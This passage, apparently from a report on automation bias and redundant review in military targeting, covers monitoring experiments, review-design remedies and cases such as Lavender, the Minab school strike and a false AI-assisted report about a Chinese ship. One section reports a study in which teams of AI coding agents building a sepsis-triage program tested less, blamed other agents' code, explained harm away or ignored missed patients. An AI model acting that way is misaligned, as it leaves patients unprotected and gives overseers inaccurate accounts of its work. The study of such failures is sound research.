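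Later experiments in Berlin measured how much each person checked. The first, by Domeinski and colleagues in 2007, found that people made fewer checks when they believed a partner was monitoring the same automation. According to Cymek and colleagues, people working alone in that study checked nearly everything, so a pair could have done only slightly better.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey therefore compared pairs with individuals on a busier task. Thirty-six people ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis, they had to open two readings, starting within five seconds. Half of them were told that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only the team's result would count.

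| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 (78%) |
| Person in a pair | 85 (59%) |
| The pair together | 125 (87%) |

If both partners had checked as much as people did alone, and had chosen independently which diagnoses to check, the pair would have covered about 137, or 25 more than the 112 that one person covered. Pairs actually covered 125, so the second person added 13. Because the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), Cymek and colleagues conclude that the loss of effort can cancel the benefit of a second person. With so few participants, the non-significant result is weak evidence of no benefit. But the pairs had most of their advantage in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked more and people in pairs slightly less, until the gap almost closed.

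That experiment measured effort, not errors caught, because the automation never failed. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) included failures. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even a pair's combined results were no better than one person's. In another group, people who shared the monitoring expected feedback on their individual performance. They checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had found a similar pattern with 46 people, although expecting feedback reduced the loss of effort without eliminating it.

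Research on real workplaces doesn't settle whether a second reviewer helps. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) found too little evidence to conclude that a second check reduces errors in giving medicines. Most of the studies it reviewed had not established whether staff checked independently, so some may have measured the effect of a second signature instead of a second check. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, 2023) reviewed industries outside healthcare. It found few studies, and these did not show that two people detect more errors than one.

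### Why each person does less

Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. One explanation, from Karau and Williams, is that people work hard on a shared task only if they expect their effort to affect a result they care about. A second reviewer who thinks the first has probably caught everything has little reason to open the target record. Loafing tends to be worse when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the task seems unimportant, and when the partner is good at the task.

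People who share a checking task may not notice that they are checking less. In the chemical-plant experiment, paired participants checked far less than those working alone, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated or liable they reported feeling. Asking a targeting cell whether everybody takes the checks seriously is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

Diffusion of responsibility is a related problem, in which people fail to act because they assume somebody else will. Darley and Latané studied it in 1968 among bystanders to emergencies. A loafing analyst opens the image of the warehouse and barely looks at it, while an analyst who believes checking the image is the lawyer's job never opens it. Reminding people to be thorough might help the first analyst, but the second needs to know who is responsible for checking the image.

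Rank can keep someone who has noticed a problem from speaking up. A captain who sees vans at the loading dock may stay quiet because a colonel has already called the warehouse a priority. Airlines began training crews to deal with this kind of problem some 40 years ago, after accidents that investigators blamed on the crew. Shively, Lachter and colleagues say this training, known as crew resource management, includes ways for pilots to draw out their teammates' opinions. None of the monitoring experiments measured deference to rank, and pairing students at random is a poor way to study it.

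People can also defer to their juniors. A commander who isn't a lawyer has good reason to accept a junior lawyer's view of the law, but may wrongly treat the lawyer's signature as evidence about who uses the building.

### Four signatures on pairing 17

Suppose an analyst, a weapons planner, a lawyer and a commander sign the 40-target plan in turn on the same screen. Each does a reasonable job on pairing 17:

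| Who signs | What they check | What they take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The building in the image matches the record | The software has checked that the record is current |
| Weapons planner | The weapon can destroy a building of this size | The analyst knows what is inside |
| Lawyer | The expected harm to civilians is below the limit | The analyst has confirmed the label behind the estimate |
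| Commander | All three have signed | Somebody would have objected if anything were wrong |

If all four had independently checked who uses the building and each had missed 30% of such errors, the cell would have missed fewer than one in 100. Because nobody checked, it misses all of them, and the log contains four approvals with no indication that nobody made this check.

The first remedy is to make each signature cover a specific claim. Instead of "Approved", the analyst could sign the line "Current use confirmed from image dated ____", and the software could keep the pairing out of the plan until someone fills in the date. The weapons planner would sign only for the weapon. If nobody has signed for the building's current use, the commander can see the gap. The other three reviewers' signatures would no longer count as extra checks of the image, though the analyst could still fail to look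 at it carefully.

### In turn or at once, blind or open

Four ten-minute reviews take 40 minutes if done one after another and ten minutes if done at the same time, plus the time needed to settle disagreements. The headquarters needs about the same number of reviewers either way. Working in turn saves effort when an early reviewer removes a pairing, because the others can skip it. It also lets the lawyer use what the analyst has found, such as that the building is now a shop.

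Reviewing in turn is risky because later reviewers see that earlier ones have approved. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less and less over time, and so missed more of the remaining defects than people checking alone did. A headquarters with an excellent analyst should therefore expect later reviewers to become less careful.

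A blind review avoids this by hiding earlier verdicts. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, guidance from a patient-safety organisation, gives an example from chemotherapy. A pharmacist calculates the dose and prepares the syringe, and a nurse then recalculates the dose from the order without knowing the pharmacist's result. A check can therefore be blind even when people work in turn. In a targeting cell, the screen could show the lawyer the images and reports but hide the analyst's signature until the lawyer has recorded a verdict.

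The commander has to see some of the other reviewers' judgments, because someone has to resolve the objections. But the screen could show each objection and its evidence without showing how many people approved. The commander learns little about pairing 17 from a row of green ticks, which also makes it harder to justify reopening the question.

Open discussion has advantages too, since one person may know something that explains what another has seen. *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration* (Bakx, 2010) suggests that having two pilots in an Apache helicopter can help when enemy troops are hard to recognise. A cell can get the benefits of both independent review and discussion if its members record separate verdicts before they talk. The most junior person should speak before anyone senior gives an opinion.

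The headquarters also has to decide whether two people should check the same things. Suppose each person has ten minutes for a pairing, and together they must answer who uses the building and whether the weapon suits it. If both people answer both questions, each question gets two five-minute checks, whereas dividing the work gives each question one ten-minute check. For illustration, assume a five-minute check misses 30% of errors and a ten-minute check misses 20%.

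If each five-minute check misses 30% of errors, two independent checks together miss 9%, compared with 20% for one longer check. But if sharing the work leads each person to miss 50%, the two short checks together miss 25%, and dividing the questions between them is better. Having both people check the same questions is better as long as each misses fewer than about 45% of errors.

In the 40-target plan, two analysts could separately judge the six buildings with the oldest records, where a mistake is most likely to kill civilians. They would record their verdicts blind and expect to see their own results afterwards. The cell could divide the remaining checks, with one person answerable for each. Someone would still have to review the whole plan, because dividing the checks leaves nobody responsible for noticing questions that aren't on the list.

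### AI teams and the named safety lead

The same gap appears when AI agents divide up a job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with another goal. In the main task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between more safety and lower cost.

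Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two.

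Neither adding reviewers nor telling them to look for safety problems in the whole system reliably closed the gap. The researchers tried assigning a reviewer to each coder, having the coders review one another and having the manager review everything. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably work either.

Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it, including code written by others. Averaged over the five models, teams with a lead caught 26 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams. Teams whose manager wrote a safety specification at the start caught 15 points more, teams with both caught 32 points more, and single agents caught 24 points more.

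To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' records. Agents in ordinary teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did, they were less likely to fix it. Some blamed another agent's part, explained the harm away or ignored it. Differences in testing, discovery and repair statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. Srinivasan and colleagues note that this doesn't prove cause, because they observed these behaviours and did not assign them.

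The results were less clear on a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. A safety lead alone helped only some models. A lead together with a written specification brought most teams close to the single agent's score, but one model's team still scored eight points lower. All five models came from one company, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

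In the experiment, as in the targeting cell, everyone had a part to do and few looked at the whole result. The experiment gives a headquarters reason to try a named lead, but the size of the improvement may be different with people. AI developers train agents to stay within their instructions, which may explain why the coding agents left one another's parts alone. Officers may step outside their assigned jobs more readily, but they also get tired and worry about contradicting a superior, and the experiment didn't try to reproduce either of these.

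The sepsis task also measured a choice between safety and cost, so some of the improvement may come from greater caution rather than better detection. In a headquarters, greater caution would mean removing more sound pairings along with the flawed ones. An exercise with seeded errors should therefore count both the flawed and the sound pairings that reviewers remove.

If a headquarters appoints a lead, the lead's authority matters as much as the title. The AI safety lead could change any part of the program. The human equivalent is an officer who reads the whole plan and can remove pairing 17 without asking the analyst's section or the weapons planners. A lawyer who only comments on one column of the screen has much less power to prevent a bad strike. Other people may relax because there is a lead, but if the lead misses 30% of flaws and a second reviewer's miss rate rises from 30% to 50%,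 the two together still miss only 15%.

### Software as the other reviewer

A headquarters that is short of people may use a second program to check the first program's plan. People can then rely on the second program too, and its approval could affect them much as a person's does. *Idle Minds*, a paper on teams of people and AI, reports that AI's effect on loafing varies.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested people who checked circuit boards for defects after a robot had supposedly inspected them. The analysis included 42 students, who each looked at 320 images. The images were blurred except in a small window that the students moved, which let the researchers record where they looked. For one group, the robot had marked every defect in the first 240 images but missed five of the 24 defects in the last 80. The other group worked without the robot's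 marks.

People working after the robot found an average of 3.30 of the five defects, compared with 4.23 for people working alone. Both groups looked at almost all of each board and spent a similar amount of time on it. Cymek and colleagues think that those working after the robot looked at the defects less attentively. That group's lack of practice could also explain the result, because the robot had left them nothing to find in the first 240 images. The evidence is not strong, since the reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

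If attention was the cause, an auditor can't tell from the log whether a second review was careful. The log may show that the reviewer had the warehouse image open for 11 seconds, but not whether they noticed the delivery vans. Asking the reviewer a question that can only be answered from the image would give better evidence.

The second check was still valuable. In the last 80 images, the robot alone missed five of 24 defects, and a person alone, who found about 80% of defects overall, would miss about the same number. Assuming that people left the robot's correct marks in place, the two together missed an average of 1.7. With full attention, people might have brought that down to about 0.8, so the loss of attention roughly doubled the number of missed defects.

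This worked because people could see defects that the robot had missed. Two programs can easily make the same mistakes. Suppose 80 of 100 flaws come from outdated records that both programs use, and 20 have other causes. A checking program that catches none of the 80 and 70% of the 20 catches only 14 of the 100 flaws. A buyer who tested it only on flaws with other causes would measure a catch rate of 70%.

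| What both programs share | An error that could pass both |
|---|---|
| Target records | The warehouse that is now a furniture shop |
| Imagery | A launcher under cloud in the only recent picture |
| Image-recognition model | A crane that both identify as a radar |
| List of constraints | A record that is too old, when nobody has set an age limit |

Buying the second program from another company helps with only some shared sources of error. That program may use a different image-recognition model but still read the same target records. The two Patriot batteries that reported a nonexistent missile in 2003 likewise used the same type of radar and software.

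A second check can be useful even when it runs on the same model as the system it checks. The safety leads in the AI experiment ran on the same model as the coders, but they improved several teams' programs because they had a different job. Unlike a program that checks only whether the plan is consistent, one told to "find evidence that this building is no longer an ammunition store" and given new imagery could catch the error in pairing 17, even if it uses the same model as the planning software.

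A headquarters can measure how much the two programs' errors overlap by testing both on the same 100 known flaws. If each misses 30 and their errors are independent, about nine flaws will get past both. If 25 get past both, the second program catches only five of the 30 that the first missed, and the headquarters would probably gain more by giving the second program a separate source of data.

The screen should also hide the second program's verdict until the analyst has recorded their own. The analyst may still rely on the program to catch mistakes later, so the headquarters should count the flaws found by the analyst and the program separately and show analysts their own results.

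## Training reviewers and holding them answerable

A headquarters can warn reviewers that the software makes mistakes, expose them to those mistakes in exercises, or teach them to build a plan without the software. Researchers warn participants in most experiments on automation bias, but many participants still follow wrong advice. Practice with real failures works better, though mainly against the kind of failure people have practised on.

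### Warnings and briefings

Skitka's flight-monitoring experiment with individuals and pairs also compared three briefings. The experimenters gave all the students the usual warning that the aid could fail. They told one group that they could check the aid's directives and a second group that they had to. They told the third group that they had to check as well, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

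The "could check" group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives (64%), and the "must check" group followed 3.31 (55%), which was not a significant improvement. The group that learned about the errors followed 2.59 (43%), significantly fewer than either other group. No briefing significantly reduced omission errors, and adding the word "Verify" to each directive had no effect on either kind of error.

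Describing a mistake may help people recognise it, while an order to check adds little to what they already know. The students who heard about the errors may also have guessed what the experimenters wanted, but they still followed more than 40% of the wrong directives. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which fits these results if "prevent" means "eliminate".

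### Meeting the machine's errors

Most of the evidence on practice with failures comes from a laboratory in Berlin, where engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Software reported and diagnosed faults, and the students could check a diagnosis by opening the relevant readings.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this task in 2008 with 24 participants. Some received wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had received wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that five of the 24 participants (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, which is too few to show how many errors the training prevented.

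In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tried the same idea with missed alarms. They warned all 23 students in the analysis that the software could fail. About half also practised with software that failed to announce two of ten faults, and the experimenters told them after each practice unit how many faults they had detected. In the test, the software missed two faults and then misdiagnosed another.

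When the software missed its first fault, 80% of the students who had only heard a warning overlooked it too, compared with 18% of those who had practised. At the second miss the figures were 22% and 18%, so the warned students seem to have learned from a single failure what the others had learned from practice. In a headquarters, that first failure could result in a launcher firing on friendly troops.

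Practice with missed alarms did not reduce commission errors. About 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 study in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more but did not make them watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing.

The larger of the two 2012 experiments tested how long the benefit of experiencing a failure lasts. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All 88 then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

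| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Manzey and colleagues report this difference as significant (p < 0.03). Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.05, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers expected a longer run of correct diagnoses to increase errors, but it didn't do so significantly. The longest session lasted only about two hours, so this result may not hold for a reviewer who works with reliable software for months.

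The early failure also lowered students' trust in the software, and trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking didn't decline as trust returned. They opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% among students who hadn't experienced a failure, and didn't take significantly longer. A reviewer who reports trusting the software may therefore still be checking it properly.

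Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it. But when the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the readings showed, four of the five couldn't report them correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it had been much too low. An exercise should therefore score whether a reviewer finds the flaw, not just whether they open the image.

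These results suggest that an exercise plan needs both a bad pairing, such as the warehouse, and a missing target, such as a launcher that the software didn't flag. Reviewers also need to hear afterwards what they missed, because otherwise approving a seeded error will seem to them like another good experience with the software. None of these experiments tested whether practice with one cause of bad pairings helps with another, so a reviewer who has learned to look for outdated records may still overlook a weapon that can't see through cloud.

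### Doing the work without the machine

Being able to do the task by hand did not protect people from wrong advice. In the other 2012 experiment, 56 students learned to diagnose and manage faults manually and passed a test on the procedures. Fourteen then continued by hand, and the other 42 used one of three aids. One aid only diagnosed faults, another also recommended actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student approved.

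After 18 correct diagnoses during the experiment, the aids gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 aided students (43%) followed it, with no significant difference between the aids. Thirteen of the 14 students working by hand diagnosed the same fault correctly. The aided students had the same manual training, so they would presumably have done about as well without the advice.

A reviewer still needs those skills, because someone who can't judge a pairing independently has little basis for rejecting one. The same experiment gives some evidence that automation can weaken such skills. After two hours with the aids, all the students went back to working by hand. Those whose aid had left the repairs to them controlled the oxygen level better than they had at the start, while those whose aid had carried out the repairs did slightly worse.

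Their ability to diagnose faults didn't suffer, perhaps because they had kept checking the software's diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues describe the evidence of lost skill as weak, but suspect that a two-hour session understates the loss over months or years. They also cite a 1995 planning experiment by Endsley and Kiris, in which people took longer to make decisions after losing their automated help. The slowdown was greatest among those whose software had carried out plans with their consent, as at level 5 on the ten-level scale.

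If the same pattern holds in a headquarters, people will keep the skills they use while reviewing. Analysts who regularly look at imagery should still be able to judge buildings, but nobody will practise choosing weapons or scheduling tankers if the software does both. The headquarters could have each reviewer draft part of a plan by hand every month, including steps the software normally completes alone, and compare the draft with earlier ones to see whether the reviewer's skills are fading.

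### Why drill is not enough

A drill rehearses a known response to an expected situation. Software already handles many of those situations, so the person supervising it has to deal with the unusual ones. This takes what training specialists call adaptive expertise, which means understanding the system well enough to work through cases no procedure covers. Routine expertise, by contrast, is the ability to carry out a familiar procedure quickly and correctly.

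In Hawley's account of the Patriot missile that destroyed the F/A-18 in 2003, the order to bring the launchers to ready was familiar. Repeating it in more drills would not have prevented the accidental launch unless the drills had also taught how launcher status and engagement mode worked together. The crew that shot down the Tornado had trained for speed, so more of the same practice might only have led them to make the same mistake faster. The Army's board of inquiry called for another look at how much expertise such lethal systems require.

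Reviewers trained only to use the approval screen can confirm that a proposed strike's expected harm to civilians is below the limit, but they may not know that this figure is worthless if the target building is mislabeled. Teaching them how the software works takes longer than teaching them which buttons to click, and what they learn can go out of date whenever the software changes.

Kahn and colleagues (2024) recommended that organisations create and maintain qualification standards for how well users understand such systems. For strike reviewers, a standard could include questions about how one error affects the rest of a plan. For example, an examiner could change the label on one building and ask which other parts of the plan the reviewer no longer trusts. A reviewer who names only the confidence score has missed the estimate of civilian harm and perhaps the choice of weapon.

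### Did military education protect the cadets?

Military education is only one possible reason why the West Point cadets in the survey by Kahn and colleagues followed wrong advice less often than the civilians. The two groups differed in many other ways:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Where they came from | A US military academy | Nine countries, including the US |
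| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Education in science or engineering | 59% | 36% |
| Average AI knowledge score, from 0 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Right answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

Selection could explain part of the difference. West Point chooses its students, and people who want to become officers may already be less inclined to change their minds on someone else's advice. The cadets also volunteered for the study, and 236 of the 529 whom the course director invited completed the survey.

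Skill at the task is another possible explanation, because someone who can identify the aircraft confidently has less reason to accept wrong advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but each score came from only five rounds. If those rounds were equally difficult, chance probably accounts for more than half of the variation in scores within each group. Adjusting for such a rough measure removes only part of any real difference in skill.

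The three-year gap also matters. Kahn and colleagues argue that it doesn't undermine the comparison, because identifying an aircraft from its shape requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they also attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to tools that became available after 2022. By 2025, many people had seen AI fail outside military education, when a chatbot gave them a confident wrong answer.

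The statistical model adjusts for several of these differences, but not for country. In the model, AI background didn't significantly predict errors, which counts against the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI. Their broader military training could still have helped, but so could selection, skill or nationality.

A fairer test would randomly assign cadets from the same class to practise with faulty advice either before or after the survey. Until someone runs one, a headquarters has little reason to excuse academy graduates from exercises with seeded errors.

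### Answerable for accuracy or for speed

Training improves a reviewer's ability to check a plan, but the reviewer also needs a reason to look for evidence that the machine is wrong. Making reviewers answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions gives them one. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, people held accountable in either of these ways showed less automation bias.

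Other studies have found less consistent effects. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but holding students accountable eliminated this difference. An attentive person has many chances to notice the errors of an aid that is wrong four times in ten, so the benefit of accountability might be smaller with software that is wrong once in 40 pairings.

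Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights didn't significantly change their performance. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible for a flight that an experimenter can add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and it doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

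A commander whose superiors reward speed has a strong reason not to check. Suppose two commanders each review 1,000 pairings a month, of which 25 are flawed. One spends 20 seconds on each pairing and approves them all, while the other spends five minutes on each and catches 20 of the flaws. If superiors eventually learn of one bad strike in ten, the faster commander averages 2.5 known mistakes a month and the careful one 0.5. The careful commander also spends 78 more hours a month on reviews. Superiors see that delay every day, but they may take months to notice a difference of two mistakes, and may then attribute it to luck.

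Punishing commanders after a bad strike doesn't fully correct this incentive. If two commanders each approve an outdated target record without checking it, and one building is empty while the other is full of customers, both have made the same mistake, but judging them only by the results would punish one and leave the other's habits unchanged. Superiors would do better to ask what each commander checked and whether the evidence available at the time should have changed the decision.

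Penalties for missed flaws can also drive commanders to reject sound pairings, so commanders should be held accountable for both errors. Speed still matters when a launcher is about to move, but a commander who has ten minutes and decides in two should get no credit for finishing early.

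## What happened in Gaza and Iran

Researchers who run an experiment know which advice was wrong and what each participant could see. After a real strike, outsiders usually know only that software played some part and that a person gave the approval. Three questions help to establish whether automation bias was involved:

- Did evidence against the machine's output exist at the time?
- Could the reviewer reach that evidence in the time allowed?
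- Did the reviewer fail to use it?

A mistaken approval shows automation bias only if evidence of the mistake existed, the reviewer had access to it, and there was enough time to check it. Suppose an aircraft bombs the furniture shop in pairing 17. If nobody had photographed the building since the enemy left, the intelligence was at fault, because the reviewer had nothing to find. If another command had a photograph of the delivery vans, but the reviewer had only 20 seconds and no access to it, the procedure was at fault, because even a very sceptical reviewer would probably have approved the strike. If the reviewer had ten minutes and could open the photograph with one click, the likeliest explanation is too much trust in the plan.

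Public reporting on recent wars rarely answers all three questions.

| Case | Did contrary evidence exist? | Could the reviewer reach it in time? | Did the reviewer fail to use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants | Probably, in the raw intelligence | Disputed | Disputed |
| The school in Minab, Iran | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| An AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship | Yes | Probably | Probably, in the analyst's case |
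| A vehicle near Barisha, Syria | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown |

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the journalist Yuval Abraham's account of Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as targets. Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings to strike. According to Common Dreams, Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets.

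Early in the war, according to claims quoted in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the software had chosen somebody or to examine the raw intelligence. One source quoted there said the staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure that the person was male. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites +972's account of evidence that the system erred up to 10% of the time.

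Checking that the target is male can catch only mistakes in which the target is a woman. If Lavender wrongly marked ten people in every hundred, the reviewer could remove any women among the ten, but male civilians would always pass the check, so approval was nominal for those errors.

The source described a personal habit, which doesn't settle whether the officers showed automation bias. If the army told them that they didn't need to look at the intelligence, they did roughly what it asked, and the army had accepted the errors in advance. But an officer who had ten minutes and access to the intelligence, and chose to spend 20 seconds, would fit the definition even if the check was optional.

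In a statement The Guardian published in April 2024, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues side partly with the military. In a footnote to their 2026 paper on cadets, they call the early reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect", citing later reporting by Dwoskin. They write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. The footnote doesn't set out the evidence, and they treat the controversy as outside their paper's scope. The footnote is a reason to doubt the 20-second figure, but it doesn't disprove that figure.

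In their explanation, the most important decision also comes before the review, when a commander chooses the confidence level. Suppose a system lists 1,000 people at a strict level, 20 of them wrongly, and 5,000 people at a looser level, 500 of them wrongly. Choosing the looser level adds 480 wrongly listed people, even if the reviewers are just as careful. Training them to resist automation bias would do little about that choice.

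### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. According to The Decoder, President Trump at first blamed Iran, but US investigators later thought American forces were probably responsible.

Reported death tolls from the strike vary. The Intercept (2026) gives more than 150, most of them children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Daily Beast put the figure at about 168. The highest estimate, 175 to 180, appears in Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a digest of other outlets' reports.

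The apparent cause closely resembles the error in pairing 17. Particle.news cites a CNN report that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military site. If so, checking the plan for consistency would not have exposed the mistake.

According to The Decoder's headline, the military missed a note recording that the site was a school. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison of listings with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies of this kind for a person to examine.

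Nobody has said publicly whether the people who approved the strike could see the note. It might have been in a database that their screens didn't show, or on the screen when they had no time to read it. Or they might have had time and trusted the target list. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and only the last is automation bias.

The pace of the first day is weaker evidence of rushed review than it seems. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. A small staff could not have checked that many properly in a day, but the 24 hours cover only the strikes, and planners can review a fixed building long before a war begins. If the school had been on a target list for months, a lack of time can't explain the mistake, though it might if the site entered the plan in the last few hours. An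 investigator would therefore want to know when somebody nominated the site and who last opened its record.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. According to Particle.news, early findings pointed to bad data, and investigators were asking whether faulty intelligence in AI systems had led commanders to approve the strike. In September, Bloomberg cited officials as saying that the review pointed to old intelligence and imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI.

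"Overreliance" could refer to several failures. A reviewer may have ignored a visible note, which would be automation bias. Or the command may have removed a manual check because it expected the software to do the job, or too few analysts may have remained to make the check. Without the review itself, the term gives reason to suspect automation bias but does not establish it.

### What the software did

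Bloomberg also reported that the Maven Smart System had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. The same article quotes David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, who said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. Particle.news quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, as saying that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets, and reports that he insisted people had approved the strike.

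These statements are compatible, because Maven could have proposed the school as a target and an officer could have approved it. Knowing that a person approved a target doesn't answer any of the three questions. A person also approved some of the mistaken Patriot engagements of 2003.

Other software may have contributed. A source familiar with the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarised many intelligence reports. The source said people still drove targeting, and Anthropic's terms of use require people to make any decisions on military targets. CBS News could not verify whether the military had used Claude in the Minab strike. If it had, a summary that left out one line about a school would have hidden the problem from anyone who read only the summary. That would be an omission error by the reader, but there is no public report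 that it happened.

A recommendation from Maven doesn't prove that AI caused the strike either. Officers drafting the plan by hand from the same database would have found the same wrong entry. But they would have had to open the record to copy the location, and might have seen the note. It would be useful to compare how likely someone is to notice the note in each process, but nobody has published that comparison.

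### Staff cuts and later changes

Before the war, the Pentagon cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Two current defence officials told The Intercept that the number was still nine in July 2026. Officials also said that the remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as the one in Minab. The Daily Beast reports cuts of up to 90% in the Pentagon's oversight offices.

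The cuts might have affected the strike as well as the investigation, since people whose job is protecting civilians have a reason to ask who uses a building. Current and former officials told The Intercept that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to protect civilians. But no public report links a specific job cut to the missed note, and the centre's staff might never have seen this target even before the cuts.

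The Pentagon describes the change as a reorganisation. *Pentagon concedes it's reworking how it wants to handle efforts to minimize civilian casualties* reports its position that it is reassessing the work and has moved these functions into the combatant commands, including Central Command. The move has an advantage, because a specialist in the same building as the targeting staff can object before a strike. But the specialist then works for the commander whose strikes he or she may need to question, and a headquarters that received the task without extra staff would have gained very little.

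Keating, drawing on Bloomberg's September report, writes that Palantir has since upgraded Maven to re-review the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This could catch an error like the one in Minab only if the software checks sources outside the database that contains the error, such as notes, recent images or public maps. Central Command could test this by running the upgraded software on the Minab record as it stood on 27 February.

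Neither sort of change covers what happens after a disaster. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, points out that after grave civilian harm, no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. The command could limit a pause to targets whose records came from the same database and had gone equally long without confirmation, because those records are the most likely to contain the same mistake.

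### The false report about a Chinese ship

The clearest recent case involves an intelligence report, not an engagement plan. In spring 2026, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

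Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

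The intelligence must have contained evidence against the chatbot's answer, since officials found the error by examining it. The analyst had given at least some of the same material to the chatbot, and public accounts mention no deadline that would have prevented a second look. If the analyst accepted the answer without going back to the manifest, this was automation bias. Keating calls the case a textbook example, but notes that CNN's report doesn't show exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. The analyst may have checked the answer and misread the manifest, which would be an ordinary mistake.

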